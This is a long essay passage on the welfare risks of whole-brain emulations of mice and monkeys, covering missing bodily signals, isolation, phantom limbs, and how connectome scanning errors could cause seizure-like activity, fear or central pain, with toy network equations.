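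Rodents also depend on company when young, but there is less evidence of lasting harm when isolation starts in adulthood. In *Pro-social 50-kHz ultrasonic communication in rats*, rats that lived alone for four weeks after weaning no longer responded normally to other rats' friendly calls. A week with companions restored their normal response, and rats isolated after adolescence responded normally. Mice may recover less well. *Adolescent Social Isolation Induces Persistent Impairments in Emotional Discrimination and Helping Behavior* found that mice isolated for two weeks after weaning, then kept in company for two months, were still bad at telling other mice's emotional states apart. Adult rodents might still suffer while they are alone, because an animal can be miserable for a month and still pass a social test afterwards.

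Isolation should be a greater concern for monkey emulations than for mouse emulations, partly because of this evidence from adults and partly because a monkey's company is harder to replace. Mice get a good deal from the warmth and smell of a nest. Monkeys groom each other, recognise individuals and keep track of alliances, so a monkey emulation that woke up alone would presumably miss particular animals. European law similarly gives non-human primates as an example of animals for which prolonged isolation counts as severe.

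### Losing the feeling in a limb

A disembodied emulation has also lost its limbs, and animals and people who lose limbs don't simply forget them. The American psychologist Edward Taub operated on monkeys, cutting the sensory nerves from one arm where they enter the spinal cord but leaving the motor nerves intact. The monkeys stopped using the numb arm, although they could still move it, and began using it again when Taub restrained the good one. He concluded that they had learned not to use the arm because their first attempts after surgery had failed. Some of his monkeys also bit their numb fingers. Researchers disagree about whether animals do this because the limb hurts or because they no longer feel it as their own.

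People who have lost a limb can report what they feel, and many feel pain in the missing limb. Doane cites a review of 1,576 amputations in which nearly 93% of patients still felt the limb in some form, sometimes with a ring on the missing finger. Limakatso, Bedwell and colleagues (2020), in *The prevalence and risk factors for phantom limb pain*, pooled studies published since 1980 and estimated that 64% of people with amputations have this pain. The same team's later survey in South Africa, also called *The prevalence and risk factors for phantom limb pain*, found a rate of 72%. *Pain After Lower Limb Amputations* used a registry in Heidelberg and found a rate of 58% among 360 patients, ranging from 43% of those who had lost part of a foot to 85% of those with amputations through the knee. Schwingler, Moman and colleagues (2021), in *Prevalence of postamputation pain and its subtypes*,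 warn that rates vary widely between studies, so a pooled figure is only a rough guide.

A young brain can apparently adapt to some losses that an adult brain cannot. People born without a limb seldom report phantom pain, though some do feel a phantom limb. Doane describes a report on 24 children with amputations, in which none who had lost the limb before the age of six developed a phantom. According to *Hunger and Satiety Gauge Reward Sensitivity*, mice eat almost normally if researchers destroy their hunger neurons soon after birth, but starve to death if researchers do so in adulthood.

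An emulation of an adult mouse has never had a body, but it is like an amputee rather than a brain that grew up without one. The brain it copies developed with four paws, a tail and whiskers, and the emulation's wiring still represents each of them.

How far the comparison holds depends on what causes phantom pain, which researchers have argued about for more than a century. Some attribute it to the cut nerves, whose ends can grow into sensitive tangles called neuromas that send spikes to the brain without any stimulus. Treating a neuroma sometimes stops the pain, and so can a local anaesthetic injected near the spine, where the cell bodies of the sensory nerves are. But neuromas can't explain all phantom pain. *Prevalence of residual limb pain and neuromas after upper extremity amputation* (List, Klieverik and colleagues, 2025) found painful neuromas in only about 22% of people who had lost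 an arm or part of one, far below the usual figures for phantom pain. Doane also doubted that a damaged nerve could by itself produce the feeling of a ring.

The other explanations place the cause in the brain or spinal cord. Doane favoured the physiologist Walter Cannon's principle that neurons become oversensitive when they lose their usual input. In cats, neurons in the spinal cord overreacted to stimulating drugs within 18 hours of losing their sensory nerves. More recent researchers have pointed to changes in the brain's map of the body. More than a decade after Taub's operations, others examined some of his monkeys and found that the part of the cortex that had responded to the arm now responded to the face. For a while, many thought that this takeover caused phantom pain, but scans of people before and after amputation have since shown that the map of a missing hand can survive largely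 unchanged for years.

If phantom pain comes from misfiring nerve endings, a disembodied emulation should not have it, because it has no nerve endings, unless its engineers filled in the missing nerves with random spikes, which would act like a neuroma in every nerve. If the pain comes from neurons becoming oversensitive, it should develop only over hours or days, and only in a model detailed enough for its neurons to adapt. If it comes from a lasting map of the body with nothing to match it, it could begin at once. Amputees usually feel the phantom limb immediately after the operation, which suggests that the phantom itself, though not necessarily the pain, does not depend on slow changes.

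The South African team also found that people with persistent pain before the amputation were more likely to have phantom pain afterwards. If a mouse spent its last weeks in pain from skull surgery, its emulation might inherit some of that pain.

### Why silence is not neutral

Losing blood, breath or food endangers an animal much sooner than losing limbs, eyes or companions. The brain constantly monitors blood, breathing and food, and many of the sensors it uses are active even when nothing is wrong. If one of these sensors stops signalling, the brain responds as though something had gone badly wrong in the body.

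A simple model shows why. Suppose that a sensor fires at a rate $s_0$ when the quantity it measures is at its normal value $x_0$, and that its rate changes by $k$ for each unit by which the quantity departs from normal:

$$s = s_0 + k(x - x_0).$$

A brain that relies on this sensor has to work backwards from the firing rate to the state of the body. If an emulation has no body and the engineers set the input to zero, the brain's estimate becomes

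$$x = x_0 - \frac{s_0}{k}.$$

With invented but reasonable figures, a pressure sensor might fire 40 times a second at a normal blood pressure of 100 millimetres of mercury, and one more time a second for each extra millimetre. Silence would then correspond to a pressure of 60 or below, which in a mouse would suggest heavy bleeding. For a sensor that fires more as the quantity falls, $k$ is negative and silence corresponds to an excess. Silence means that all is well only when $s_0$ is about zero, as it is for most pain fibres. Real sensors are less regular than this, and the brain combines several of them, but the direction of the error should be right.

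The table applies this to six signals. The last column is an inference from living animals and people.

| Signal | Normal level in a healthy animal at rest | How the brain responds to its absence | Likely state of an emulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leptin, a hormone from body fat | Always in the blood, and higher in fatter animals | As if the fat stores were gone | Persistent hunger |
| Pressure sensors in the large arteries | A burst of spikes with each heartbeat | As if blood pressure had collapsed | Bodily alarm, felt or unfelt |
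| Carbon dioxide sensors in the brainstem | Moderate, steady activity | As if there were too little carbon dioxide | Weak urge to breathe |
| Stretch sensors in the lungs | A burst with each breath | As if the lungs were not filling | Breathlessness, if the urge to breathe is strong |
| Balance organs in the inner ears | Steady and equal on both sides | Unsteadiness if both are silent, spinning if only one is | Mild, or severe vertigo |
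| Pain fibres | Almost silent | As if nothing were injured | Neutral |

Leptin is the clearest case of a missing bodily signal because some mice are born unable to make it. These mice are very fat, yet they behave as if they were starving. They eat voraciously, let their body temperature drop and are usually infertile. Leptin injections reverse most of this. According to *Obesity*, a review of the condition's causes and treatment, leptin and insulin constantly restrain the brain's hunger neurons, which become active when the two hormones fall. An emulation without simulated hormones would lack this restraint. Unlike people born without a limb, these mice have not adapted to the lifelong absence, so the brain's response to missing leptin must be largely inborn.

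The effect of losing the blood pressure signal is less clear. When surgeons cut the nerves from an animal's pressure sensors, its heart races and its blood pressure rises sharply, because the brain responds as if the pressure had collapsed. Over the following days, the average pressure drifts back toward normal but still fluctuates widely. An emulation might adapt similarly if it ran for days and included the slow processes involved, but most early runs would be too short. It is also unclear how much of this an animal feels. People are not normally aware of their blood pressure, but those who lose these nerves have attacks of pounding heart, sweating and anxiety. Part of that anxiety may come from feeling the heart pound, which an emulation without a heart could not do.

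The absence of a signal can also prevent distress. The feeling of suffocation comes mainly from a rise in carbon dioxide. When researchers completely paralysed volunteers, ventilated their lungs and raised the carbon dioxide in their blood, the volunteers still felt desperate for air. Conversely, people born without a normal response to carbon dioxide can hold their breath with little discomfort. If the carbon dioxide sensors in an emulation's brainstem sent no signals, its drive to breathe would fade, and it might not be troubled by having no lungs.

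But engineers might activate the carbon dioxide sensors unintentionally. These sensors are neurons in the brain, so a whole-brain emulation would include them, though not the gas they respond to. If an engineer tried to wake the cortex by adding the same extra drive to every neuron, the sensors would become more active too. In a living mouse, that activity would mean that carbon dioxide was building up, so the emulation could wake feeling that it was suffocating. A safer method would exclude the neurons that monitor the body from the extra drive and set their activity separately.

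### Neurons that make hunger unpleasant

A brain can correct its blood pressure without the animal feeling anything, so we need separate evidence that bodily signals can feel bad. The best evidence comes from hunger. In *Neurons for hunger and thirst transmit a negative-valence teaching signal*, Betley, Xu and colleagues (2015) examined whether activity in AGRP neurons is unpleasant in itself. These neurons, in the hypothalamus, become active when an animal lacks energy and make it look for food.

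The researchers first made the hunger neurons sensitive to light, so that they could switch these neurons on in well-fed mice. Each mouse ate two gels with different flavours and no nutrients, one with the light on and one with it off. The mice's preference for the flavour they ate with the light on then fell. In another test, a light switched the neurons on whenever a mouse entered one side of a box. Over seven sessions the mice learned to avoid that side, and they kept avoiding it when the light no longer came on.

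Betley and colleagues then gave hungry mice no food, only a drug that silenced the neurons. The mice came to prefer the flavours and places they associated with the drug. Well-fed mice did not come to prefer the place, presumably because they had little hunger to relieve. Together, the experiments suggest that activity in these neurons has negative valence and that stopping it brings relief. The team got similar results when they activated neurons that drive thirst.

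The unpleasantness seems fairly mild. Pairing the light with a new taste did not make mice avoid that taste, whereas pairing a taste with a drug that causes nausea does. The mice also never learned to press a lever or poke their noses into a hole to switch the neurons off, which animals readily do to avoid an electric shock. Researchers also disagree about whether the neurons work mainly by being unpleasant. *Hunger neurons drive feeding through a sustained, positive reinforcement signal* found that mice came to prefer foods they ate shortly after their hunger neurons had been active, as if hunger had made the food more rewarding. The review of obesity suggests that the activity is rewarding when food is available and unpleasant when it isn't, which could reconcile the two views. A disembodied emulation would have no food, so on either account the activity would probably be unpleasant for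 it.

It would also have no way to make the feeling stop. In a hungry mouse, these neurons quiet down within seconds of food appearing, before the mouse has eaten any. Betley and colleagues let well-fed mice press a lever for food while the light kept the neurons active for two hours, whatever the mice ate. On the first day the mice worked as hard as hungry ones. By the fifteenth session they had nearly stopped pressing, apparently because the food did not relieve their hunger. Mice in a separate test still ate as much as ever when they didn't have to work for food. Eating would also fail to quiet these neurons in an emulation with a simulated mouth but no simulated digestion.

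A lack of leptin corresponds to much worse hunger than a missed meal, whereas an hour of mild hunger is a small harm. An emulation would also neither eat nor starve to death, so its hunger could continue for as long as it ran. A programme that ran several copies for weeks without hormones could therefore produce a great deal of hunger while its engineers were checking something else, such as the visual cortex.

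### The least a simulated body must supply

These findings suggest that engineers building a body for an emulation should supply its inner signals before anything else. The absence of a breath or a heartbeat affects the brain within seconds, and mice start eating some minutes after their hunger neurons are activated. Students in blank surroundings took more than a day, on average, to start hallucinating, and solitary adult monkeys deteriorate over days or weeks. Short runs therefore expose an emulation mainly to errors in its inner signals.

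Signals from inside the body are the easiest to supply. Slow ones such as leptin, insulin, salt and body temperature change little within an hour, so engineers can hold each at the value recorded from a warm, fed and watered mouse. This takes one number per signal and no simulated stomach. For blood pressure, they could play a recorded pulse into the nerves from the arteries. This would be better than a constant average, because the nerves fire in bursts in a living animal and nobody knows how a brain would respond to a steady signal.

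Breathing needs a small loop, because the brain sends out a command for each breath and should feel the lungs fill. Carbon dioxide can follow an equation as simple as

$$\frac{dC}{dt} = m - vC,$$

where $C$ is the amount of the gas in the blood, $m$ is the rate at which the body produces it, and $v$ measures how hard the emulation is breathing. The gas settles at $m/v$. If the emulation breathes harder the level falls, and if it breathes less the level rises until the urge to breathe returns. The danger is that a wiring error might block the command to breathe. Then $v$ would be zero, $C$ would climb without limit, and the engineers would have built a machine for suffocating a mouse. They should cap $C$ at its normal resting value, which costs a little realism and removes the risk.

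Touch and movement come next and should be provided together, because an emulation that could move but not feel would be like Taub's monkeys. When the brain sends a command to a leg, the signals from the leg's joints and muscles should change to match. Zubek reports that physical exercise reduced the mental effects of isolation, which is weak evidence that being able to move has some benefit even in dull surroundings. The balance organs need particular care because a fault on one side is worse than a fault on both. If engineers have data for only one ear, they would do better to mirror it than to leave the other ear without signals.

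An emulated mouse's first surroundings could be a dark, warm nest with soft material pressing on its fur. Real mice are mostly active at night and spend much of the day asleep in nests like this, so they would choose to be there. Such a nest is also far easier to simulate than a lit cage full of objects, because it needs almost no vision. Like a person in a flotation tank, the mouse would receive little outside stimulation but would still feel its heartbeat and breathing, which make the tank tolerable. An engineer who wanted to test vision could add light later, for short periods, and would then need to supply proper images rather than a uniform glow.

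Company comes last, partly because its absence takes the longest to cause harm and partly because it depends on the other layers. Harlow found that infant monkeys clung to a dummy mother covered in cloth and explored more boldly when it was there. Simply Psychology's *Harlow Monkey Experiment* notes that a bare wire dummy gave them no comfort. The feel of the cloth helped the monkeys, and an emulation without skin could not have felt it. The cloth dummy helped without moving or responding, which suggests that even a crude companion may help. For a mouse emulation run for a few hours, the warmth, pressure and smell of sleeping nestmates might be enough.

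It would probably not be enough for an adult monkey, whose companions look back at it, answer its calls and groom it in return. Perhaps only another monkey emulation could do all this convincingly. Adding one would double the number of animals at risk, and if the second emulation were faulty, the first would have to live with a companion that was frightened or in pain.

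## How scanning errors cause seizure-like activity, and what it may feel like

A badly copied brain may severely distort even healthy signals from a simulated body. Inhibitory neurons normally limit how far activity spreads. If a scan misses enough of their synapses, a light touch could set off synchronised firing across the whole cortex, much as in an epileptic seizure. Milder damage might leave the emulation awake but make ordinary sensations far too strong.

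### Errors in the wiring

When tracing software splits a neuron, the loose piece still has its synapses, but the map doesn't connect them to a cell body, so the running model loses them. When the software merges two neurons, each acquires the other's synapses. *ConnectomeBench* (2025) tests whether language models could correct such errors. It explains that people now do this by hand, comparing the traced pieces with the original images on screen, rotating them in three dimensions, and joining or cutting them.

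Splits are most likely to cut long connections. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that the software breaks an axon once per millimetre on average. A synapse 0.3 millimetres from the cell body would stay attached about 74% of the time, but one 5 millimetres away would stay attached less than 1% of the time. An uncorrected mouse brain might therefore consist of many small regions that barely communicate, each much like surgically disconnected cortex.

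Merge errors create connections that never existed. *NEURD offers automated proofreading and feature extraction for connectomics* (Celii, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2025) describes software that removes these errors from the cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex mapped by the MICrONS consortium. In the uncorrected map, more than 10,000 pairs of neurons seemed to share four or more synapses, and about 97% of these pairs turned out to be merge errors. A model that set connection strength by counting synapses would have got nearly all of its strongest connections wrong.

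The software looks for shapes that real neurons seldom have, such as a sudden change in a branch's width or an axon that doubles back toward its cell body, and cuts off everything beyond that point. This removes many false synapses, but also some real ones, mostly on axons. Errors on dendrites, the branches that receive signals, are more common near the surface of the cortex, where the branches are finest. Axons need the most correction in layer 5, one of the deeper layers.

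Mapping mouse brain tissue has no single error rate, because finding cells, tracing them and detecting their synapses are separate tasks. Finding cells is the easiest. MICrONS reports that, in a check of 1,316 cells, software recognised 99.6% of the neurons, and 96.9% of the objects it labelled as neurons were neurons. At the same rates, a map of the whole mouse brain would miss about 280,000 neurons and wrongly label about 2.2 million other objects as neurons.

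Tracing is much further from finished. By January 2025, people had corrected the axons of about 1,700 neurons, or about 1.4% of those in the cubic millimetre. *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* (Bae, Baptiste and colleagues, 2025) reports that some corrected neurons have thousands of mapped connections, so careful work does produce good results. But the map is in two parts because cutting of the tissue was interrupted, and nobody has proofread the smaller part.

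*Autoproof* (2025) calls it intractable to ensure that an entire map of this kind is correct. Proofreaders usually attach the loose fragments with the most synapses first, so if they stop early, the remaining fragments are small, but there may be a great many of them.

These figures will improve before anyone maps a whole mouse brain. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a method from the research organisation E11 Bio that gives each neuron its own combination of up to 18 marker proteins, so software can recognise two separated pieces as parts of one cell. In a small volume of mouse hippocampus, automatic tracing was eight times as accurate with this method as with single-colour labelling.

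Software also misses synapses on neurons that it has traced correctly. Two connected excitatory neurons in the cortex typically share about four synapses, so a program can miss some of them and still detect the connection. *SynEM, automated synapse detection for connectomics* estimates that a program that found 65.1% of synapses would still detect 97% of the connections. But if a model derived the strength of connections from synapse counts, they would be about a third too weak on average.

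If a scan missed the same proportion of excitatory and inhibitory synapses, engineers could correct the loss by strengthening every remaining connection. Missing more of the inhibitory ones is more dangerous, because it could cause seizure-like activity. It is also probably more likely, because most inhibitory synapses have a thinner dark band than excitatory ones in electron microscope images, which makes them harder to recognise.

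Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, point to synapses missing from the map of a fly larva's brain and warn that such omissions could add up even if each is rare. They write about human emulations, so they worry mainly about lost or distorted memories. For an emulated mouse, lost inhibition is probably more urgent.

### Settings that the images do not show

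A complete wiring map would still leave the strength of each synapse uncertain. *Reconstruction and Simulation of Neocortical Microcircuitry* (Markram, Muller and colleagues, 2015) describes a detailed model of rat cortex built from samples of cells and general rules about how cells connect. When the researchers gave the synapses their published strengths, the simulated neurons responded too weakly to one another. They concluded that the published figures were too low by a factor of about three for excitatory synapses and two for inhibitory ones. Most of the model's 1,941 types of connection had no published measurement, so the team used averages for broader groups.

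An error of this size could easily destabilize a network. If a team corrected the excitatory figures but not the inhibitory ones, its model would run with full excitation and half the proper inhibition.

Electron microscopy also reveals little about neuromodulators, chemicals such as serotonin and dopamine that change how readily whole populations of neurons fire. Neuropeptides are another large group of signalling molecules. Zanichelli and colleagues cite studies that found 500 to 850 peptides in the mouse brain, about half of them neuropeptides. Researchers have sensors for only a few neuropeptides. An emulation could be too excitable or too quiet, depending on which of these chemicals it lacked.

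GABA, the brain's main inhibitory transmitter, also acts outside synapses. It spreads through the fluid between cells and acts on receptors elsewhere on their surfaces, which steadily restrains many neurons. A connectome does not include this effect, so a model built from wiring alone would start with too little inhibition even if every synapse were correct.

Leaving out glial cells could also make an emulation prone to seizures. These cells remove potassium and the excitatory transmitter glutamate from around neurons, and a build-up of either can cause seizures. A simple model that doesn't include these chemicals avoids the problem. But a more realistic model that let them accumulate, but lacked glial cells to clear them away, might be more prone to seizures. According to Foresight Institute, the neuroscientist Renaud Jolivet complained at the 2023 workshop that other speakers had overlooked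 glial cells, and said that the field lacks computational models of what they do.

A simulation can also go wrong when the file is correct. A computer advances a simulation in small time steps and stores each value with limited precision. Linssen and Koene note that modellers often choose the step size by rule of thumb, and that some models store values in eight bits or fewer to save memory. Such choices can alter the whole network's activity, so engineers might mistake an arithmetic error for a scanning error.

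### Two equations for a runaway network

A toy network, far simpler than any brain, shows why modest errors can have large effects. It has one group of excitatory neurons that fire at rate $E$ and one group of inhibitory neurons that fire at rate $I$. The excitatory group also receives an input $h$ from outside, such as a touch. If the scan missed a share $f$ of the inhibitory synapses onto the excitatory group, the steady rates satisfy

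$$E = 3E - 3(1-f)I + h, \qquad I = 3E - 2I.$$

The excitatory neurons excite both one another and the inhibitory neurons with strength 3. The inhibitory neurons inhibit the excitatory ones with strength 3, reduced by whatever the scan missed, and inhibit one another with strength 2. These numbers are invented for illustration.

The second equation gives $3I = 3E$, so the two rates are equal. Replacing $I$ with $E$ in the first gives $E = 3fE + h$, and therefore

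$$E = \frac{h}{1-3f}.$$

With a perfect scan, $f$ is zero and the response equals the input. If 20% of these inhibitory synapses are missing, the response is 2.5 times as large, and if 30% are missing, it is 10 times as large. At one third, the formula divides by zero, so activity no longer has a steady rate and any input makes it grow without limit.

The effect is so large because the excitatory neurons excite one another so strongly that their activity would escalate without inhibition. In the intact network, inhibition cancels this excitation exactly, so a small loss of inhibition leaves a lot of excitation unopposed. Experiments suggest that much of the mouse cortex works similarly, with strong excitation that only inhibition keeps stable.

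The same equations can describe other errors, if one changes the relevant strength.

| Error in the map | Response with a 20% error | Response with a 30% error |
|---|---|---|
| Missed inhibitory synapses onto excitatory neurons | 2.5 times normal | 10 times normal |
| Missed excitatory synapses onto inhibitory neurons | 2.5 times | 10 times |
| False extra synapses between excitatory neurons | 2.5 times | 10 times |
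| Missed synapses between excitatory neurons | 0.63 times | 0.53 times |
| An equal share of all four kinds of synapse missed | 1.23 times | 1.36 times |

A scan that misses 30% of every kind of synapse is much safer than one that misses 30% of a single important kind. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether an emulation will seize. A laboratory would do better to measure its detection accuracy separately for excitatory and inhibitory synapses in each brain region.

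We also don't know whether scanning errors would make an emulation too excitable or too quiet. If thin inhibitory synapses are the hardest to detect, the emulation will be too excitable. But if splits remove mostly long excitatory axons, it may be too quiet. Some regions might also be too excitable while others are too quiet.

### What the toy network leaves out

Real neurons need a short rest after each spike, so runaway activity in an emulation would level off at some high rate or break up into bursts. Synapses also weaken temporarily when overused. And a brain has many types of inhibitory neuron in different places, whereas the toy model treats them all as one.

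The toy model also leaves out timing. If the excitatory rate takes time $\tau_E$ to adjust and the inhibitory rate takes $\tau_I$, the steady state is stable only if $f$ is below one third and $\tau_I$ is less than 1.5 times $\tau_E$. If inhibition is slower than that, it arrives too late and the network swings between too much activity and too little. So an engineer who underestimated the speed of inhibitory synapses could cause rhythmic bursts even in a network with perfect wiring.

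Most importantly, this leaves out how living brains compensate for lost inhibition. In 1998, Gina Turrigiano and colleagues blocked inhibition in cultures of rat cortical neurons. The neurons fired much more at first, but over two days their excitatory synapses weakened and their firing returned to roughly its former rate. A mouse that gradually lost a fifth of its inhibitory synapses might adapt in this way and behave almost normally. An emulation would have the whole loss from the moment it started, and could recover only if its engineers had included these slow adjustments.

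Even living brains cannot always compensate for weak inhibition. Mice with one faulty copy of the gene *Scn1a* have inhibitory neurons that fire too little. In people, the same kind of fault causes a severe childhood epilepsy called Dravet syndrome. Although the mice's brains have their whole development to adjust, the mice still have seizures, and many die young. Between seizures they are awake and behave more anxiously than other mice. They are probably the closest living counterpart to an emulation that lacks inhibition throughout its brain.

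Engineers can compensate by hand, but this may hide the damage without removing it. Suppose the scan missed 20% of the inhibitory synapses on average, making the toy network respond 2.5 times too strongly. The engineers could restore the normal response by weakening the synapses between excitatory neurons by 20%. But in a small region where the scan missed half of the inhibitory synapses, the response would still be 10 times too strong, and where it missed more than about 53%, activity would still run away. The brain's average firing rate would look healthy, but the engineers would in effect have only confined the seizure to one part of the brain.

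### Synchrony in a model of rat cortex

The rat cortex model of Markram and colleagues shows a similar sensitivity in a much more realistic circuit. It has about 31,000 neurons in 0.29 cubic millimetres, joined by about 37 million synapses. The team gave the neurons a steady push toward firing, then varied the concentration of calcium in the simulated fluid around them. Calcium makes synapses more likely to release transmitter, and this effect is stronger at excitatory synapses than at inhibitory ones.

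At a calcium concentration of 2 millimolar, which is usual in brain-slice experiments, neurons throughout the simulated circuit fired together in slow bursts. In a larger version with about 140,000 neurons, the bursts came roughly once a second. At 1 millimolar, close to the level in a living brain, the bursts disappeared and the neurons fired irregularly and out of step. The team then found the same difference in recordings from real slices of cortex at high and low calcium.

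The change between the two states was abrupt. Lowering the calcium concentration from 2 to 1.3 millimolar shifted the balance between excitation and inhibition toward inhibition by a factor of about 3.5. Near the transition, a drop of only 0.15 millimolar made the neurons fire much less synchronously. An engineer could easily make an error of that size, because the concentration is a single number that someone has to choose.

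Markram and colleagues also blocked groups of neurons one at a time. Blocking basket cells, inhibitory neurons that act on other neurons' cell bodies, moved the circuit toward synchrony more strongly than blocking other inhibitory neurons did. Blocking pyramidal cells, the main excitatory neurons, moved it away from synchrony. Blocking only the neurons' connections had corresponding effects. This is nearly a direct test of scanning errors, since a synapse missed by a scan transmits nothing in the model, just like a blocked one. It suggests that proofreaders should prioritize basket cells' axons.

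The most worrying result for an emulation's welfare concerns sensation. The team surrounded the circuit with six more like it and stimulated some of the fibres carrying signals from the thalamus. At the living brain's level of calcium, the response grew with the number of active fibres and stayed local. At 2 millimolar, one spike in each of only four fibres set off an all-or-nothing response that spread through all seven circuits. Because weak and strong signals would produce much the same response, an emulation in that state could hardly tell a faint touch from a hard pinch.

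However, the synchronous bursts were not seizures. Healthy slices of cortex also produce them, and they look more like the slow waves of deep sleep. The model's wiring also came from rules about which cells lie close together, and Zanichelli and colleagues cite the neuroscientist Yves Frégnac's criticism that this yields a brain that is realistic only in a statistical sense. The calcium level at which this model changes state is therefore a poor guide to where an emulation of a particular mouse would change. But real slices also switched when the calcium changed, so the sensitivity itself is probably not an artefact.

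### What a seizure is like

Seizures often stop people from experiencing anything, and seizure-like activity in an emulation would matter less if it always did the same. In a typical absence seizure, the two sides of the brain fire together about three times a second for around ten seconds. The person, usually a child, stops and stares, then carries on without knowing anything has happened. In a tonic-clonic seizure, which involves stiffening and jerking, people are unconscious for the minute or two it usually lasts.

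Sandberg told Ars Technica that the equivalent of an epileptic seizure in an emulation would suggest that it probably wasn't conscious, but would be "getting closer to something that might be worrisome."

He is right about generalised seizures, which involve both sides of the brain from the start, if emulated brains resemble human ones in this respect. Regions that all fire at once can't exchange the varied signals that consciousness seems to need. But some generalised seizures consist of a single jerk, and people often remain aware throughout. Forgetting also complicates the evidence, because someone who remembers nothing of a seizure may have felt nothing, or may have felt something that the brain couldn't store.

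Focal seizures, which start in one part of the brain, are a much bigger exception. Many people stay fully aware during them and can describe them afterwards. They may smell burning rubber, see flashes, feel that a strange room is familiar, or become terrified for no reason. In 1956, the neurologist Denis Williams reviewed about 2,000 patients with epilepsy and found 100 who felt an emotion as part of their seizures. Of these, 61 felt fear, 21 felt depression, and only nine felt a pleasant emotion.

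Only about 3% of all his patients felt fear, but fear is considerably more common in people whose seizures start in the temporal lobe, especially in or near the amygdala, a structure deep in the brain that helps detect threats. Surgeons have also produced sudden fear in some patients by stimulating the amygdala with an electrode. So the fear can come directly from abnormal activity in a circuit that normally responds to danger, and not only from a patient's reaction to having a seizure.

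Focal seizures can also impair awareness. When a seizure in the temporal lobe makes someone unresponsive, recordings often show slow waves, like those of deep sleep, over much of the rest of the cortex. Hal Blumenfeld and colleagues at Yale have argued that the seizure disrupts the structures beneath the cortex that keep it awake. If an emulation's engineers kept its cortex active by adding excitatory input to every neuron, the emulation might stay conscious through a seizure that would have made a mouse lose awareness.

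Rodents can't tell us whether their seizures are frightening, but they do show some lasting effects. In a procedure called kindling, researchers repeatedly stimulate a rat's amygdala with electricity until each stimulation causes a seizure. After many such seizures, the rats become unusually fearful, even between seizures, and resist being picked up. This fits the human evidence, though fearful behaviour between seizures doesn't prove that the seizures themselves are unpleasant.

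The worrying part of Sandberg's remark is therefore right, but the reassuring part is too broad. A seizure also shows that an emulation has become fairly good. Neurons cannot fire in synchrony if they are disconnected or firing at random. A model needs working connections over some distance to seize, and once it has them, it may soon be able to do more. Engineers who see their first whole-brain seizure should probably conclude that the model feels nothing at that moment but might feel something after the next few corrections.

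A focal seizure in an emulation could also last longer than one in a mouse. In a living brain, neurons run short of energy and substances such as adenosine build up during a seizure, which helps to end it, usually within a few minutes. Simple neuron models leave out these processes. If a wiring error kept the amygdala of an otherwise calm emulation active, the emulation could feel fear for the whole run.

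### Pain without an injury

Brain damage can also cause pain directly. In 1906, the French neurologists Jules Dejerine and Gustave Roussy described patients with damage to the thalamus who had severe, lasting pain on one side of the body, though nothing was wrong with that side. Doctors now call this central pain, and it can follow damage to the thalamus or to the pathways that carry pain and temperature signals to it.

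Central pain is not rare after strokes or spinal cord injuries. A Danish study published in 1995 followed 207 people after strokes and found that 8% developed it within a year. A pooled analysis from 2020 put the figure for all strokes at about 11%, and at more than half in some groups whose strokes affected the thalamus or part of the lower brainstem. After a spinal cord injury, some people feel burning in legs that have otherwise lost all sensation. In an Australian study of these injuries, about a third of the patients had central pain below the injury five years later.

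Patients often describe the pain as burning or freezing. A draught or the touch of a bedsheet can set it off, although many patients can no longer tell warm from cold in the painful area. One explanation is that signals of harmless cooling normally inhibit the brain's pain circuits, and pain results when those signals are lost. Healthy people can feel something similar by laying a hand on alternating warm and cool bars. Neither temperature hurts alone, but together they produce a burning sensation that can be quite painful.

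If this explanation is right, a scan that misses temperature pathways could cause central pain. The fibres that carry temperature signals are long and thin, so tracing is likely to split them. An emulation that lost most of its cooling signals but kept its pain circuits might be in pain even with no activity in its pain fibres. Studies of rats give some support to the comparison with living animals, since a small bleed in the sensory part of the thalamus makes rats react to light touch as if it hurt.

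Sandberg's virtual painkillers would leave out the signals that correspond to pain. This would work for a pinched tail, but not for central pain, such as pain that starts in the thalamus, unless the engineers knew which activity inside the brain to remove.

The strongest reason to doubt that scanning errors would cause central pain is that this pain often begins weeks or months after a stroke, which suggests that the brain first has to reorganise or become oversensitive. An early emulation that ran for a few minutes with fixed synapses would have no chance to do this. But some patients have the pain from the start, and scanning errors might directly create the imbalance that a living brain reaches slowly. A short run of a damaged emulation therefore carries less risk of central pain than a stroke of the same extent, but probably still some.

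### Why partial damage may be worse than gross failure

An emulation that almost works may be worse off than one that seizes. If the scan misses 40% of the relevant inhibitory synapses, activity in the toy network grows out of control, and a brain in that condition probably feels nothing. If the scan misses 30%, the network still responds in proportion to its input, but ten times too strongly. An engineer would see the reduction from 40% to 30% as progress, but it might take the emulation from unconsciousness to a state in which every touch is overwhelming.

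Responses also last longer near the limit. If the two groups of neurons adjust equally fast, a network with 33% of those synapses missing responds a hundred times as strongly as normal, and the response takes about 16 times as long to fade. Similarly, people with nerve damage sometimes describe pain that continues well after the touch that caused it.

One reason not to take this too literally is that nobody knows whether stronger firing means a stronger feeling. In some circuits it might mean no change or even relief. The extra gain would also amplify pleasant signals as well as unpleasant ones. And most partial damage to living brains doesn't hurt, since more than 90% of the people in the Danish study had no central pain within the year.

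The evidence from emotions suggests, though, that errors would cause distress more often than pleasure. Of the 100 patients whose seizures brought on an emotion, nine felt something pleasant. The true share of pleasant emotions is probably higher, because seizures often start near the amygdala and patients may be more likely to mention terror than a moment of contentment. Even so, misfiring emotion circuits in people seem to produce unpleasant feelings much more often than pleasant ones.

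An emulation would also have far more faults than the brain of a typical stroke patient. A stroke usually destroys tissue in one place, but scanning errors occur throughout the brain, including in the circuits for fear, pain, hunger and breathing, so there are many more chances for one to cause distress.

A brain-wide seizure is also obvious in any recording, and engineers will want to stop it even if they aren't concerned about welfare. But a small overactive region in the amygdala may hardly change the average firing rate. The model could then pass its tests, and somebody might save it as a checkpoint and build on it for months. Metzinger's fear that the first conscious machines would be defective applies particularly well to this stage of development.

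Engineers could reduce the risk by starting the emulation with excitation that is too weak and raising it gradually. If the toy network lacks 30% of its inhibitory synapses onto excitatory neurons, halving the strength of the synapses between excitatory neurons lowers the response from ten times the normal level to 0.63 times. The engineers could then correct the map and raise the excitation in small steps, undoing the last step whenever any region began to respond too strongly. This would take longer, and some faults would stay hidden until late in the process. It also would not prevent central pain, which can come from missing signals rather than from too much activity.

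## Finding and switching off distress in a mouse brain

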